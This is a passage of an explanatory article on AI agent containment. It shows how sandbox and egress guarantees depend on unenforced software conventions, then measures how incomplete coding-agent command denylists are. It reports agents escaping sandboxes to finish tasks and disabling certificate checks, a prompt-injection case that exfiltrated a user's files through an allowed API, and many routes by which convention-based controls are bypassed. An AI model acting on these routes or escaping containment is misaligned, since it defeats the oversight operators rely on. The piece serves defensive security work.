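# AI Containment Guarantees That Depend on Software Conventions: How to Find, Measure and Replace Them

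## What a containment guarantee assumes about other software

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or a web service. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A program around the model, called the runtime, sends it the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. The loop repeats until the model signals that it is done or the runtime reaches a limit on the number of steps. For example, an agent asked to put next week's weather into a spreadsheet will query a weather service and then write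 a file.

Agents often act with the full authority of the person who started them, so a wrong step can delete that person's files or publish their secrets. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three sources of trouble: a user who directs the agent to do harm, a model that does harm nobody asked for, and an outside attacker. Attackers often use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a page, file or message that the agent will read. Having a person approve every action is a weak defence. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Containment instead limits what the agent can reach, whatever the agent or anyone else intends.

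AI containment relies mostly on two kinds of control. A sandbox is an environment that lets the program inside it see certain files and processes but little else on the machine. An egress control limits the network traffic that leaves the sandbox (egress), often by means of a proxy, an intermediary that receives requests, checks them and passes them on. A containment guarantee is the resulting claim that the agent cannot reach or change anything outside a stated boundary. Some of these guarantees hold only while other people's software behaves as it customarily does. Customary behavior that others rely on but no mechanism enforces is a convention, and anyone who builds or judges a limit needs to know how many conventions it depends on.

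### The guarantee in full

Written out, a containment guarantee has two conditions. If the mechanism works, and if the environment assumptions hold, then the property holds. In symbols:

(M ∧ E) → P

M covers the sandbox or proxy. E covers the environment assumptions, which are the statements about other software that must be true for the guarantee to hold. P is the part people remember, such as that no data leaves except to approved destinations.

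Common Criteria (2022), an official standard for evaluating the security of computer products, uses the same form: a product solves its stated security problem if it meets its own requirements and its surroundings meet theirs. Assumptions may concern only the surroundings. Evaluators take them as true and they are "not tested in any way", although an evaluation may still show that an assumption is unrealistic. A third-party component without evaluation evidence also counts as part of the surroundings, with the stated objective that it "works as intended". This is a reasonable division of labour, since a laboratory that examines an operating system cannot also examine every firewall a customer might put in front of it. But the laboratory vouches only for the implication, so whoever deploys the product is left to vouch for E, the condition that the surroundings meet their requirements.

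A guarantee does not apply to a system that violates its assumptions, and there may be no visible sign that anything is wrong. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on the fine print of security proofs, gives the example of row-hammer attacks, which change a memory cell without writing to it. The proofs it discusses rely on a model in which a cell can change only when it is written to. After a successful attack, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real machine is exposed.

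They also looked for signs that people drop the conditions, using the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code meets its specification. In February 2018, Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". This is only an indication, because the count can include pages that deny the claim. The second result for a search on the proofs was an FAQ page explaining why they don't guarantee this. In its own FAQ, the seL4 project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include the boot code, the handwritten assembly and the cache handling, all reviewed by hand. Even specialists need time to understand a guarantee properly. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week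 to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

Security guarantees for AI agents are also conditional, and some papers state the conditions more prominently than others. *Trident* (2026) proves a bound on what an agent can ever execute, and another on how far untrusted content can steer its plan, under five groups of assumptions. One is that tool metadata accurately describes what the tools do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists seven assumptions and names deployments that break them, such as an agent whose memory carries over between sessions or one that runs a browser the monitor cannot see. The title of *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) states no condition, but its proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor. The proof is by induction: the starting state is safe, and the monitor blocks any action that would violate the rules,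 so every state the system can reach is safe. If an action bypasses the monitor, the induction does not cover it, and the theorem no longer guarantees that later states are safe.

### The cooperation test

A limit that holds even when a program does not cooperate is an enforced mechanism. It is stronger than a convention, which holds only while the program cooperates.

A setting that points programs to a proxy fails the test. Firma's *The sandbox boundary*, the documentation of a sandboxing tool, calls it "a convention, and the agent can choose to ignore it". The blog post *proxy agents* (2026) concludes that enforcement has to happen below the application. Written instructions also fail the test. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined keep security guidance in text files for the model to read, and later text in the same conversation can override that guidance.

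A system can pass the test for one property and fail it for another. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, where the agent's tool calls and the scripts it writes appear as the same file and network operations. The paper distinguishes confinement from authorization. Confinement means that no effect leaves the machine until the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile. Authorization means that the monitor releases only the right effects. *Kairos* does not guarantee authorization, partly because authorization depends on the agent not deliberately disguising where its data came from.

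Their objection to monitors inside an agent's own framework rests on the same reasoning. Such a monitor sees only the tools the agent declares, and it cannot see a script that the agent writes and runs. The claim that everything passes through the monitor then becomes "an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism". Kairos also assumes that the channels it watches are the only ones, that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker, and that the host and the monitor are sound. Enforcement therefore still depends on some assumptions, but the agent's good behaviour is no longer one of them.

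### Where the test comes from

The idea is half a century older than these systems. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that sought a way for US Air Force users with different clearances to share one computer safely. Existing systems could not do this. The panel found that their designers "never considered other than a benign environment", in which any violation was presumably an accident.

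The panel recommended building on the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson compared a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, with these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory area, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was also far too large to verify.

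The reference monitor has its own E. Anderson listed what the concept assumes: correct identification of users, physical protection, protected communications and working hardware. The panel also observed that networked computers accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, which is already a convention about someone else's software.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a case closer to that of an agent. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Lampson asked for a solution that prevents any program from leaking, even if some programs stop working under confinement. He treated confinement as a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, so it does not depend on the program's own character.

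The simplest rule sufficient to confine a program that keeps no memory between calls is that it may call no other program. Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical" and replaced it with a transitive one, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. If an agent uses an outside web service, its operator normally cannot confine that service, because it runs on someone else's machine, and so has to trust it. Misplaced trust may go undetected because, as Lampson pointed out, a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong output.

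Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on containment. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check for authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Checks at start-up are easy to forget. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's own content take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project.

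Their principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism based on explicit permission tends to refuse legitimate access, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in one based on explicit exclusion tends to allow access it should refuse, which can go unnoticed for a long time in normal use. Engineers say a control fails closed if it refuses cases it does not recognise, and fails open if it permits them.

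Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many commercial systems of 1975 had features that prevented only mistakes. Some had enough of these features that any breach was likely to be deliberate, but Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security. Similarly, a convention that keeps well-behaved programs inside a boundary is useful, but it can't support a containment guarantee.

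### Whose behaviour a guarantee relies on

Environment assumptions about software concern three parties. The first is the contained program, which is the agent and every tool and script it starts. The second is the services that program may reach, including web services, package servers and tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol, or MCP). The third is the wider ecosystem, the many people who set the names, protocols and interfaces that the limit's rules are written in.

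The plain cooperation test covers the contained program but does not settle what the permitted services will do. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. The agent could reach Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload a user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company's engineers wrote. In the notation above, M held and E did not. The engineers had assumed that traffic to an approved destination was harmless.

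Assumptions about the ecosystem are harder to see because no single supplier is responsible for keeping them true. For example, a rule that permits a domain name depends on the name continuing to refer to the same service, and a rule that inspects one protocol depends on programs continuing to use that protocol for the same job.

Conventions can fail in four ways, and a threat model that contains only attackers leaves out three of them. A tool may break a convention by accident because its programmer never implemented it. An attacker may break it on purpose. An agent may break it while looking for another way to finish its task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete an assignment, and expects more capable models to be better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Finally, an ordinary software update may change the behaviour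 that the limit relied on. Hempel and colleagues make this point about guarantees inside an agent's framework, which somebody has to re-establish every time the agent changes.

### Lists, misconfiguration and drift

An allowlist permits only what is on the list, while a denylist permits everything except what is on the list. In the documentation of Blaxel, which sells sandboxes, a denylist means that "all domains except these are reachable". These labels are unreliable. Docker calls one of its examples a "denylist policy", but the example refuses all traffic except to a few package repositories, which makes it an allowlist. Readers can tell which kind a policy is by checking whether it permits a destination that isn't listed.

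A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a control weaker than its owner intended or believes. The control may be working as built, so testing its code will not reveal the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy.

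Convention drift is a change in other software's behaviour that makes an environment assumption false. Unlike a misconfigured control, a drifted one was correct when its owner set it up and became incorrect later, without anyone changing it. Tools that run on someone else's servers are especially prone to drift. An operator can read a locally installed tool's code and pin its version, but Anthropic warns that a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval.

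## Listing the conventions a guarantee depends on

Nobody can check the environment assumptions, E in the notation above, until they are written as separate statements about particular software. The builder first writes the claimed limit as one sentence, such as "the agent can reach only approved websites". The builder then goes through the contained program, the services it may reach and the wider ecosystem, and lists everything their software must do, or must not do, for that sentence to be true. For each statement, the builder asks who has to comply, whether anything binds them, what happens if they don't, and how anyone would notice.

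A useful statement is specific enough that a reviewer could show it to be false. "The network is secure" is too vague to test, but a reviewer can check "every program in the sandbox sends its web requests to the proxy" by examining the programs, and will usually find exceptions.

The question about binding needs a strict answer. A contract binds a supplier less firmly than an enforced mechanism would, because it only offers a remedy after a breach. A published standard binds only the people who choose to conform to it. Internet standards state their firmest requirements as MUST and MUST NOT, but a programmer can still ignore them.

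A broken assumption may show no sign of failure, so how someone would detect the failure matters as much as how likely it is. The table below covers five common limits, and the same columns can be used for any other limit.

| Limit claimed | What must be true of other software | Who must comply | What binds them | If they do not | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web traffic passes through the proxy named in the environment variables | Every program in the sandbox reads the variables and uses the proxy | Authors of every tool, library and script the agent runs | Nothing | Traffic goes straight to its destination, unchecked | Network records from outside the sandbox; the proxy's log has no entry |
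| The agent runs only harmless tools without asking | Each tool's annotations match what the tool does | Operators of the tool servers | Nothing in the protocol; perhaps a contract or a common employer | The client skips a confirmation it should have shown | Someone compares a tool's effects with its label |
| The agent can read from the web but change nothing there | Servers change nothing in response to GET, HEAD or OPTIONS | Programmers of every permitted service | The HTTP standard and their own interest | A request to read alters or deletes data | The service's owner may see the change; the agent's operator may not |
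| The agent keeps out of areas that a website has closed to crawlers | Every fetching tool reads the site's robots.txt file and follows it | The agent's vendor and the authors of other fetching tools | Nothing | The site serves the page as usual | The site's access logs, if the visitor gives its real name |
| The agent does not read the project files on an ignore list | Every program that opens files consults the list | The agent's vendor and the authors of every tool it starts | Nothing, unless the operating system enforces the list | The file's contents reach the model | File-access records from the operating system |

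### Proxy environment variables

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program receives from the program that started it. Programs often receive proxy settings this way. One example is the download tool curl, which checks for certain variables when it starts. Everything curl's *Proxy environment variables* explains that http_proxy holds the address of the proxy for requests to HTTP servers, and that similar names cover other kinds of address. If curl finds the variable, it sends its request to that proxy. The operating system only passes the text along. Curl uses the proxy because its programmers chose to write code that does so, and a program without such code will connect straight to its destination.

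GitLab's *We need to talk* traces the custom to 1994, when most web clients used one library, CERN's libwww, and so treated the proxy variables alike. Programmers then wrote their own clients. The predecessor of the download tool wget gained proxy support in 1996, and curl followed in 1998. curl also accepted the variable names in capitals, but its developers dropped HTTP_PROXY in 2009 for security reasons. The variables still have no standard, although HTTP itself has a detailed one.

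Tools handle the proxy environment variables differently. In GitLab's comparison, wget reads only the lowercase names. If both lowercase and uppercase names are set, curl, Ruby and Python use the lowercase one and Go uses the uppercase one. Java uses its own settings instead. gRPC, a library for calls between services, ignores the variable if the proxy itself uses HTTPS.

Programs differ even more in how they handle no_proxy, a companion variable that lists the hosts a program should contact directly. This variable matters most for containment because every entry exempts hosts from the limit. Ruby and Go accept ranges of numeric addresses in the list, but the other tools do not, and curl and wget interpret a leading dot differently. The same list can therefore exempt a host for one program but not for another in the same sandbox.

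One of GitLab's customers spent a weekend on a fault of this kind. A stale exemption list had survived under the lowercase name, next to the correct list in capitals. Services written in Go read the correct list, but a service written in Ruby read the stale one and sent an internal call through the proxy instead of directly. The proxy rejected the call, so changes that users made in the web interface failed, while changes they pushed from the command line succeeded. The customer discovered the fault because the stale list exempted too little, which caused visible failures. If it had exempted too much, traffic would have skipped the proxy and everything would have appeared to work.

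Some software ignores the variables by default. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, uses them only if somebody turns on a separate setting. That setting covers all of Node.js's standard request functions only from versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0. Even then, a programmer can override the proxy inside the program.

OpenAI first used these variables to limit network access on Windows for Codex, its coding agent, but later replaced that design. Codex needed a sandbox that users could install without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. The first version used the variables to send traffic to a dead end, so that ordinary developer tools would fail and the user would have to approve any network access. OpenAI's early documentation described an experimental Windows sandbox that "disables outbound network access" by overriding these variables and substituting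 dummy versions of common network tools. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* called this type of control "only advisory". Malicious code could easily bypass it, and so would many well-meant programs that did their own networking or didn't use the variables. The redesigned sandbox runs commands as a separate Windows user whose outbound traffic the firewall blocks, but setting it up requires administrator rights. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists both an elevated and an unelevated mode among the Windows settings, so anyone assessing a Windows installation has to find out which one it runs.

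The variables are still useful when something else enforces the limit. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, describes a system in which the variables help package managers and other tools find the proxy.

A proxy that reads encrypted traffic also depends on programs accepting the certificate it presents in place of the real site's. Each language ecosystem looks for certificates in its own place, and simedw had to set five variables to cover them. A program that doesn't accept the certificate refuses to connect, so somebody notices. The risk is that someone will turn off certificate checks to make the error disappear, and simedw warns that agents are good at finding such fixes. The habit can also spread into the code they write.

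### Tool annotations

A tool server describes its tools to a client, the program that connects the agent to the server. Since March 2025, the description may include annotations, optional properties about the tool's behaviour. Four of these are hints with a value of true or false. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines the hints as follows.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume when missing |
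|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool reads and does not create, update or delete anything | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, beyond adding things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The hints about destructive changes and repeated calls matter mainly for tools that are not read-only. All four defaults assume the worst, so a client should assume that a tool with no annotations may destroy data and interact with outside systems. Assuming the worst is right, but it works only if clients apply the defaults. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that many servers come without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. The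 safe default is therefore also a convention, which the client's programmers must follow.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the specification, states that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The rule is older than that revision, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to it. Each client decides for itself which servers are trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed. In those clients, a user who installs a stranger's server also vouches for its annotations, probably without knowing it.

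This difficulty came up during the original review, before annotations existed. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

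The maintainers say a client can use the annotations to approve a read-only tool from a trusted server automatically and to ask the user before running a destructive one. A company that runs its own servers can base policy on their annotations, and a policy engine can combine annotations with other evidence, for instance to block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. But annotations don't help a model resist instructions planted in a web page, and a server's operator can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. "They aren't enforcement," the maintainers wrote, and they recommended network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft.

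They also proposed asking whether a new annotation would still be useful if some servers got it wrong, a test that works well on any row of the assumption table. If so, the annotation can stay a hint. If it is useful only when true, it needs to be a contract enforced in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

By this test, a hint that adds caution is much safer to act on than one that removes it. If a server's operator wrongly marks a tool as destructive, the user sees a needless approval request, but if the operator wrongly marks it as read-only, the user misses one that mattered. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requires approval for a tool annotated as destructive, even if it also has a read-only hint. This rule still relies on the server's operator to declare the tool destructive.

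Accurate labels can also mislead, because each describes only one tool. A tool that searches email may be read-only, as its label states. But if the same session also has a tool that reads untrusted web pages and another that sends messages, an attacker who controls one page may be able to have private mail sent out. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers attribute the risk to the session rather than to any single server. A row about annotations should therefore name the other tools that will be in the session.

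The row also needs a date, because remote tools can change after approval. Under the July 2026 specification, servers that have declared support for change notices "SHOULD" notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes, but this is not a requirement. The labels may also have been wrong on the day of installation, since researchers have found many mismatches between labels and code.

### Safe HTTP methods

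Every HTTP request begins with a method, a word for what the client wants. GET requests a page or file, HEAD requests the information about it without the content, and OPTIONS requests information about what the server supports. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE typically submit, replace, modify or remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) calls a method safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are safe in this sense.

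The definition covers what the client asks for, not what the server then does. Roy Fielding said this explicitly in a 2002 message on the web's standards lists. He wrote that HTTP is meant to make only the semantics of a GET request safe, not its results, and that if a request causes someone to lose property, the implementation is at fault. Kyle Rose, discussing the wording in another message, thought the judgment had to rest with the client alone because the client cannot know what the server is doing. The standard therefore determines who is to blame for an unexpected change, which helps browser makers but does little for someone who has lost data.

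Codex cloud, the version of the agent that runs on OpenAI's machines, has an option built on this definition. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the agent has no internet access by default. An operator who turns it on can restrict it to a list of domains, and can also have Codex block all request methods except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The block works without the agent's cooperation, but the protection depends on the permitted servers doing no more than a request's method implies. An operator who picks OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies relies on the programmers behind each of its 71 domains.

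The convention for GET and HEAD requests is safer to rely on than most. Kaphan (1995), writing from Amazon to the HTTP working group, observed that caches can answer these requests because they "conventionally have no side effects", and added that some script writers might choose to break the rule. Programmers who break it suffer the consequences themselves, because caches, search engines and browsers send GET requests freely. In 2005, a prefetching program triggered deletions on sites that had put them behind ordinary links. The owner of a busy public service therefore has a fairly strong reason to follow the convention, but the owner of a small internal tool has less reason, because no crawler visits to expose the mistake, and an attacker running a server has none.

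The operator has to say in the row which changes matter, for example that no request alters a repository, an account or a published package. Rose pointed out that one could easily count a log entry as a change of state, and on that reading almost every GET request changes something. The option also does not support a claim that data cannot leave, because a request of any method gives the server some information.

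The set of safe methods can also grow. RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) announced a new safe method in June, QUERY, which asks the server to process content sent by the client. The Codex option allows only three named methods, so it refuses QUERY. A filter that listed forbidden methods instead would let it through. An operator who had written "safe methods only" in a policy would now have to decide whether that was meant to include requests with content.

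### Files that ask software to stay away

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which are automated clients such as those that build search indexes, which parts of a site to avoid. Martijn Koster defined the original method in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues later wrote it up as an internet standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The document later uses the word MUST in many sentences, which tell a willing programmer how to comply.

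Identification is also voluntary. Crawlers choose their own names, and robots.txt groups its rules by name, so a site owner who wants to exclude one company's crawler depends on that company to identify it. If no group matches the name and the file has no general group, no rules apply. Within a group, anything the rules don't mention is open, so a typical robots.txt is a denylist.

The standard also specifies what a crawler may do when it cannot read the file. If the server reports that the file is unavailable, for example because it does not exist, the crawler may visit everything. If the server fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed, but after a reasonably long time (the standard suggests 30 days) it may treat the file as unavailable and visit everything. Crawlers may also keep a copy of the file, normally for up to 24 hours, so a newly closed area can stay open for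 a day. The file is public, so listing a private path reveals it. Koster and colleagues recommend real access control, such as HTTP authentication, for anything an owner needs to protect.

For an agent, the limit is usually a vendor's promise that the agent follows robots.txt. The vendor can keep that promise for its own page-fetching tool, but it's harder to keep for a download program or script that the agent starts, whose developer may never have considered the file. It is also debatable whether the rules apply to an agent that opens one page at its user's request, since it is automated but does not index the site as a search engine does. A careful vendor will state whether the promise covers such visits.

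A project's ignore file lists documents, often ones with passwords or keys, that a coding agent should leave alone. If only the agent's own file-reading tool checks the list, the limit doesn't apply to other programs the agent runs. Hempel and colleagues found the same weakness in monitors inside an agent's framework. An operating system can apply a rule to every process. For example, the default Codex sandbox keeps a project's version-control folder, the agent's own configuration folders and their contents read-only, so the agent can still read them but can't change them.

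### The Copilot firewall as a worked example

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code in an environment that GitHub hosts, behind a firewall that limits its internet access by default. The firewall always permits the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds package repositories, container registries, certificate authorities and hosts for downloading browsers. GitHub publishes the firewall's limitations on the page that explains how to configure it, so the conventions it depends on are easier to list than those of most vendors' products.

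A reader who goes through that page using the table will find three kinds of entry. Limits of scope are places where the control does not operate. Admitted weaknesses are ways the control itself may fail, so they belong to M, not E. The remaining entries are conventions.

| What GitHub documents | Kind | What must be true of other software | Who must comply | What binds them | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
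| The firewall does not apply to MCP servers | Limit of scope | The servers send data only where the operator expects | Authors and operators of each server | Nothing in the firewall | Data leaves with no firewall warning |
| It does not apply to processes started in the configured setup steps | Limit of scope | Setup scripts, and the packages they install, make no harmful connections | Repository maintainers and package authors | Nothing in the firewall; perhaps code review | Data leaves, or harmful code arrives, with no firewall warning |
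| It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment | Limit of scope | Software that runs elsewhere has its own limits | Whoever operates that software | Their own configuration | The firewall has no effect there |
| Sophisticated attacks may bypass it | Admitted weakness | Not applicable, since the control itself fails | Not applicable | Not applicable | Code or secrets may leak |
| The recommended allowlist permits package repositories and registries | Convention | These hosts serve packages and do not pass data on to others | Operators of each host | Nothing in the firewall | Data leaves through a permitted request |
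| An entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains | Convention | Every subdomain is as trustworthy as the main one | The domain's owner | Nothing in the firewall | The agent reaches a service that nobody reviewed |

The conventions in the last two rows come from the parts of the page where GitHub explains what the allowlist contains and how its entries work. GitHub's list of limitations includes no conventions, so someone who read only that list would miss them. The limits of scope also create conventions. Because the firewall does not cover MCP servers, an operator who claims that the agent cannot send code to an unapproved address is relying on every connected server not to send it there. The protocol describes how a server will behave only through annotations.

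The exclusion of setup steps is easy to underestimate because setup happens before the agent has done anything. Codex cloud makes the same exception and gives its setup scripts full internet access. It also gives them the operator's secrets, which it removes before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent, but the setup scripts still have both the secrets and an open network, so the guarantee depends more on the assumption about those scripts than on anything the agent does later.

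GitHub's design only partly helps people notice when a convention has failed. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change that a person will review) with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Copilot adds no such warning when the firewall permits a request or when the request comes from a process the firewall does not cover. Those are the cases in which a convention may have failed, so the operator needs a separate record of them.

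Existing settings can narrow some of the assumptions in the table. GitHub lets an operator enter a full web address instead of a domain, which restricts traffic to one scheme, one host, and one path and everything below it. This removes the assumption about subdomains. By default, administrators of individual repositories can add their own entries and turn the firewall off. An organisation's owners can withdraw both powers. Until they do, a claim about the whole organisation depends on the choices of every repository administrator, and the table needs a row for them.

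## Denylists: what they assume and how often they are incomplete

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, lines of text that tell the operating system to run a program with certain arguments. Some of these programs can delete a project or print a password, so coding agents usually check each command against lists of rules before running it. A denylist's protection depends on what all the programs it doesn't mention can do.

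### How coding agents sort commands

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual scheme as three lists. The denylist names commands the agent must never run, and the allowlist names commands it may run without asking. Any command that matches neither goes to the ask-list, where an evaluator decides whether the agent may run it. The evaluator is traditionally the user, although vendors increasingly use another AI model.

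When a command matches rules on more than one list, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent applies them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one, so if a project denies every command of a cloud provider's tool, a rule allowing just the command that lists stored files has no effect. Claude Code also splits a line that chains several commands together. It blocks the line if any of the commands is denied, and runs it without a prompt only if all of them are allowed.

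Other agents apply their rules in other orders. The agent tool described in Docker's *Permissions* applies deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so a command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs without a prompt, whereas Claude Code would prompt the user. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule applies, so an allow rule can override a deny rule earlier in the file. According to GitHub's documentation for the command-line version of Copilot, deny rules always take precedence, even if the user has allowed everything else. Anyone who copies a list from one agent to another should check that it still has the same effect.

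Other software may also be able to override a deny rule. Claude Code users, for example, can install extensions called mods. On a machine without managed settings, in a session that doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve an action that a deny rule refuses, and an auditor who reads only the list will miss this.

### The definition and its two assumptions

Chen and Lin define a denylist as a set of yes-or-no rules on the text of a command. Write c for the command, a for its arguments and L for the list. Then:

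L blocks (c, a) if and only if r(c, a) = yes for at least one rule r in L

A denylist blocks commands that match its rules and lets everything else through. This definition covers any method of matching, because some agents compare the beginning of the text and others use wildcards. OpenCode fits the definition only if no later rule allows a blocked command again.

A rule tests only the text, but the author of the list cares about what happens when the command runs. Chen and Lin therefore define an operation as a change in the state of the machine, such as the disappearance of a file. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same relevant state, however differently they work inside. A list fully blocks an operation o on a particular machine if this holds:

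for every command c on the machine and all arguments a, if (c, a) performs o, then L blocks (c, a)

A denylist is incomplete for o if it blocks some but not all of the commands that perform o. If it blocks none of them, Chen and Lin assume that its author never meant to prevent o and leave that case out of the count.

A denylist can cover every command on the machine only if two assumptions hold. The first is that its author has thought of every way to cause the unwanted effect with the programs already installed, most of which other people wrote for other purposes. The second is that no new ways appear later. An update can give an old program a new option, and a new package can bring several programs with it. Coding agents routinely install packages and write scripts, so the agent itself keeps enlarging the set of commands its denylist has to cover.

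In the notation of the guarantee, M is the code that matches commands against rules, and E is the claim that the rules are complete. Chen and Lin assume that the matching works perfectly, so every failure they report is a failure of E. Keeping E true would fall to the developers of every program the machine has or might acquire, who are under no obligation to do it and have no way of knowing that the list exists. Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

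### How many lists are incomplete

Chen and Lin took their denylists from the settings files of public projects on GitHub. They found 24,453 repositories with lists for Claude Code and sampled 1,000 of them. They added 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, whose command rules were still experimental. Together, the 1,709 lists contained 13,332 rules.

For each denylist, the researchers needed to know which commands could get past it and still have the effect it was meant to prevent. A language model read the documentation of each command on a standard Debian Linux installation and proposed ways the command might perform one of seven file operations without the help of a second command. The researchers' software ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked what had changed. To count as reading a file, for instance, a command had to print a unique token that the software had planted in that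 file. If a proposal failed, the model received the error and could revise the proposal up to five times. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

Running every proposed command guards against false alarms, because a command counted only if it had the effect. The model may not have proposed every such command, so the figures are lower bounds.

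For each file operation, Chen and Lin calculated what share of the lists that blocked at least one command performing it had a gap. The share ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. This range is not a margin of error, and it doesn't give a single percentage for denylists as a whole.

A list counts as incomplete if it misses even one command, so these percentages don't show how large the gaps are. Chen and Lin measured gap size separately by counting the commands an author would have to add before the list fully blocked an operation.

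| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

Reading is the hardest operation to block, which makes sense because so many programs read files and print something about them. Lists against reading lacked 217 commands on average, while lists against deletion, the most common kind, lacked 54. Closing every gap in every operation that a list addresses would mean adding 180 commands on average, and 603 in the worst case. That average is lower than the one for reading alone, presumably because many lists don't try to prevent reading.

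The average list has about 7.8 rules. This number can't be compared directly with the 217 missing commands, because one rule with a wildcard can match many commands, while a command with many uses may need several rules. The 217 may also include several forms of the same command, since another of Chen and Lin's comparisons covers only 144 commands in total. Even so, a few extra lines won't complete a list of this kind. Broader wildcards would catch more, but they would also block ordinary commands whose text matches.

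Denylists from well-known projects were incomplete only slightly less often. Chen and Lin grouped the lists by the project's number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. In every group, more than 44% of lists were incomplete for each operation. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but the sample contained only 11 such projects, so a single list can shift that group's result by nine percentage points or more. The share also differed little between agents and was above 46% for each of the three.

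### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The simplest is that people who write denylists don't know the commands they leave out. Using Debian's popularity rankings, Chen and Lin found that less popular commands were more likely to get past a list, except for deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

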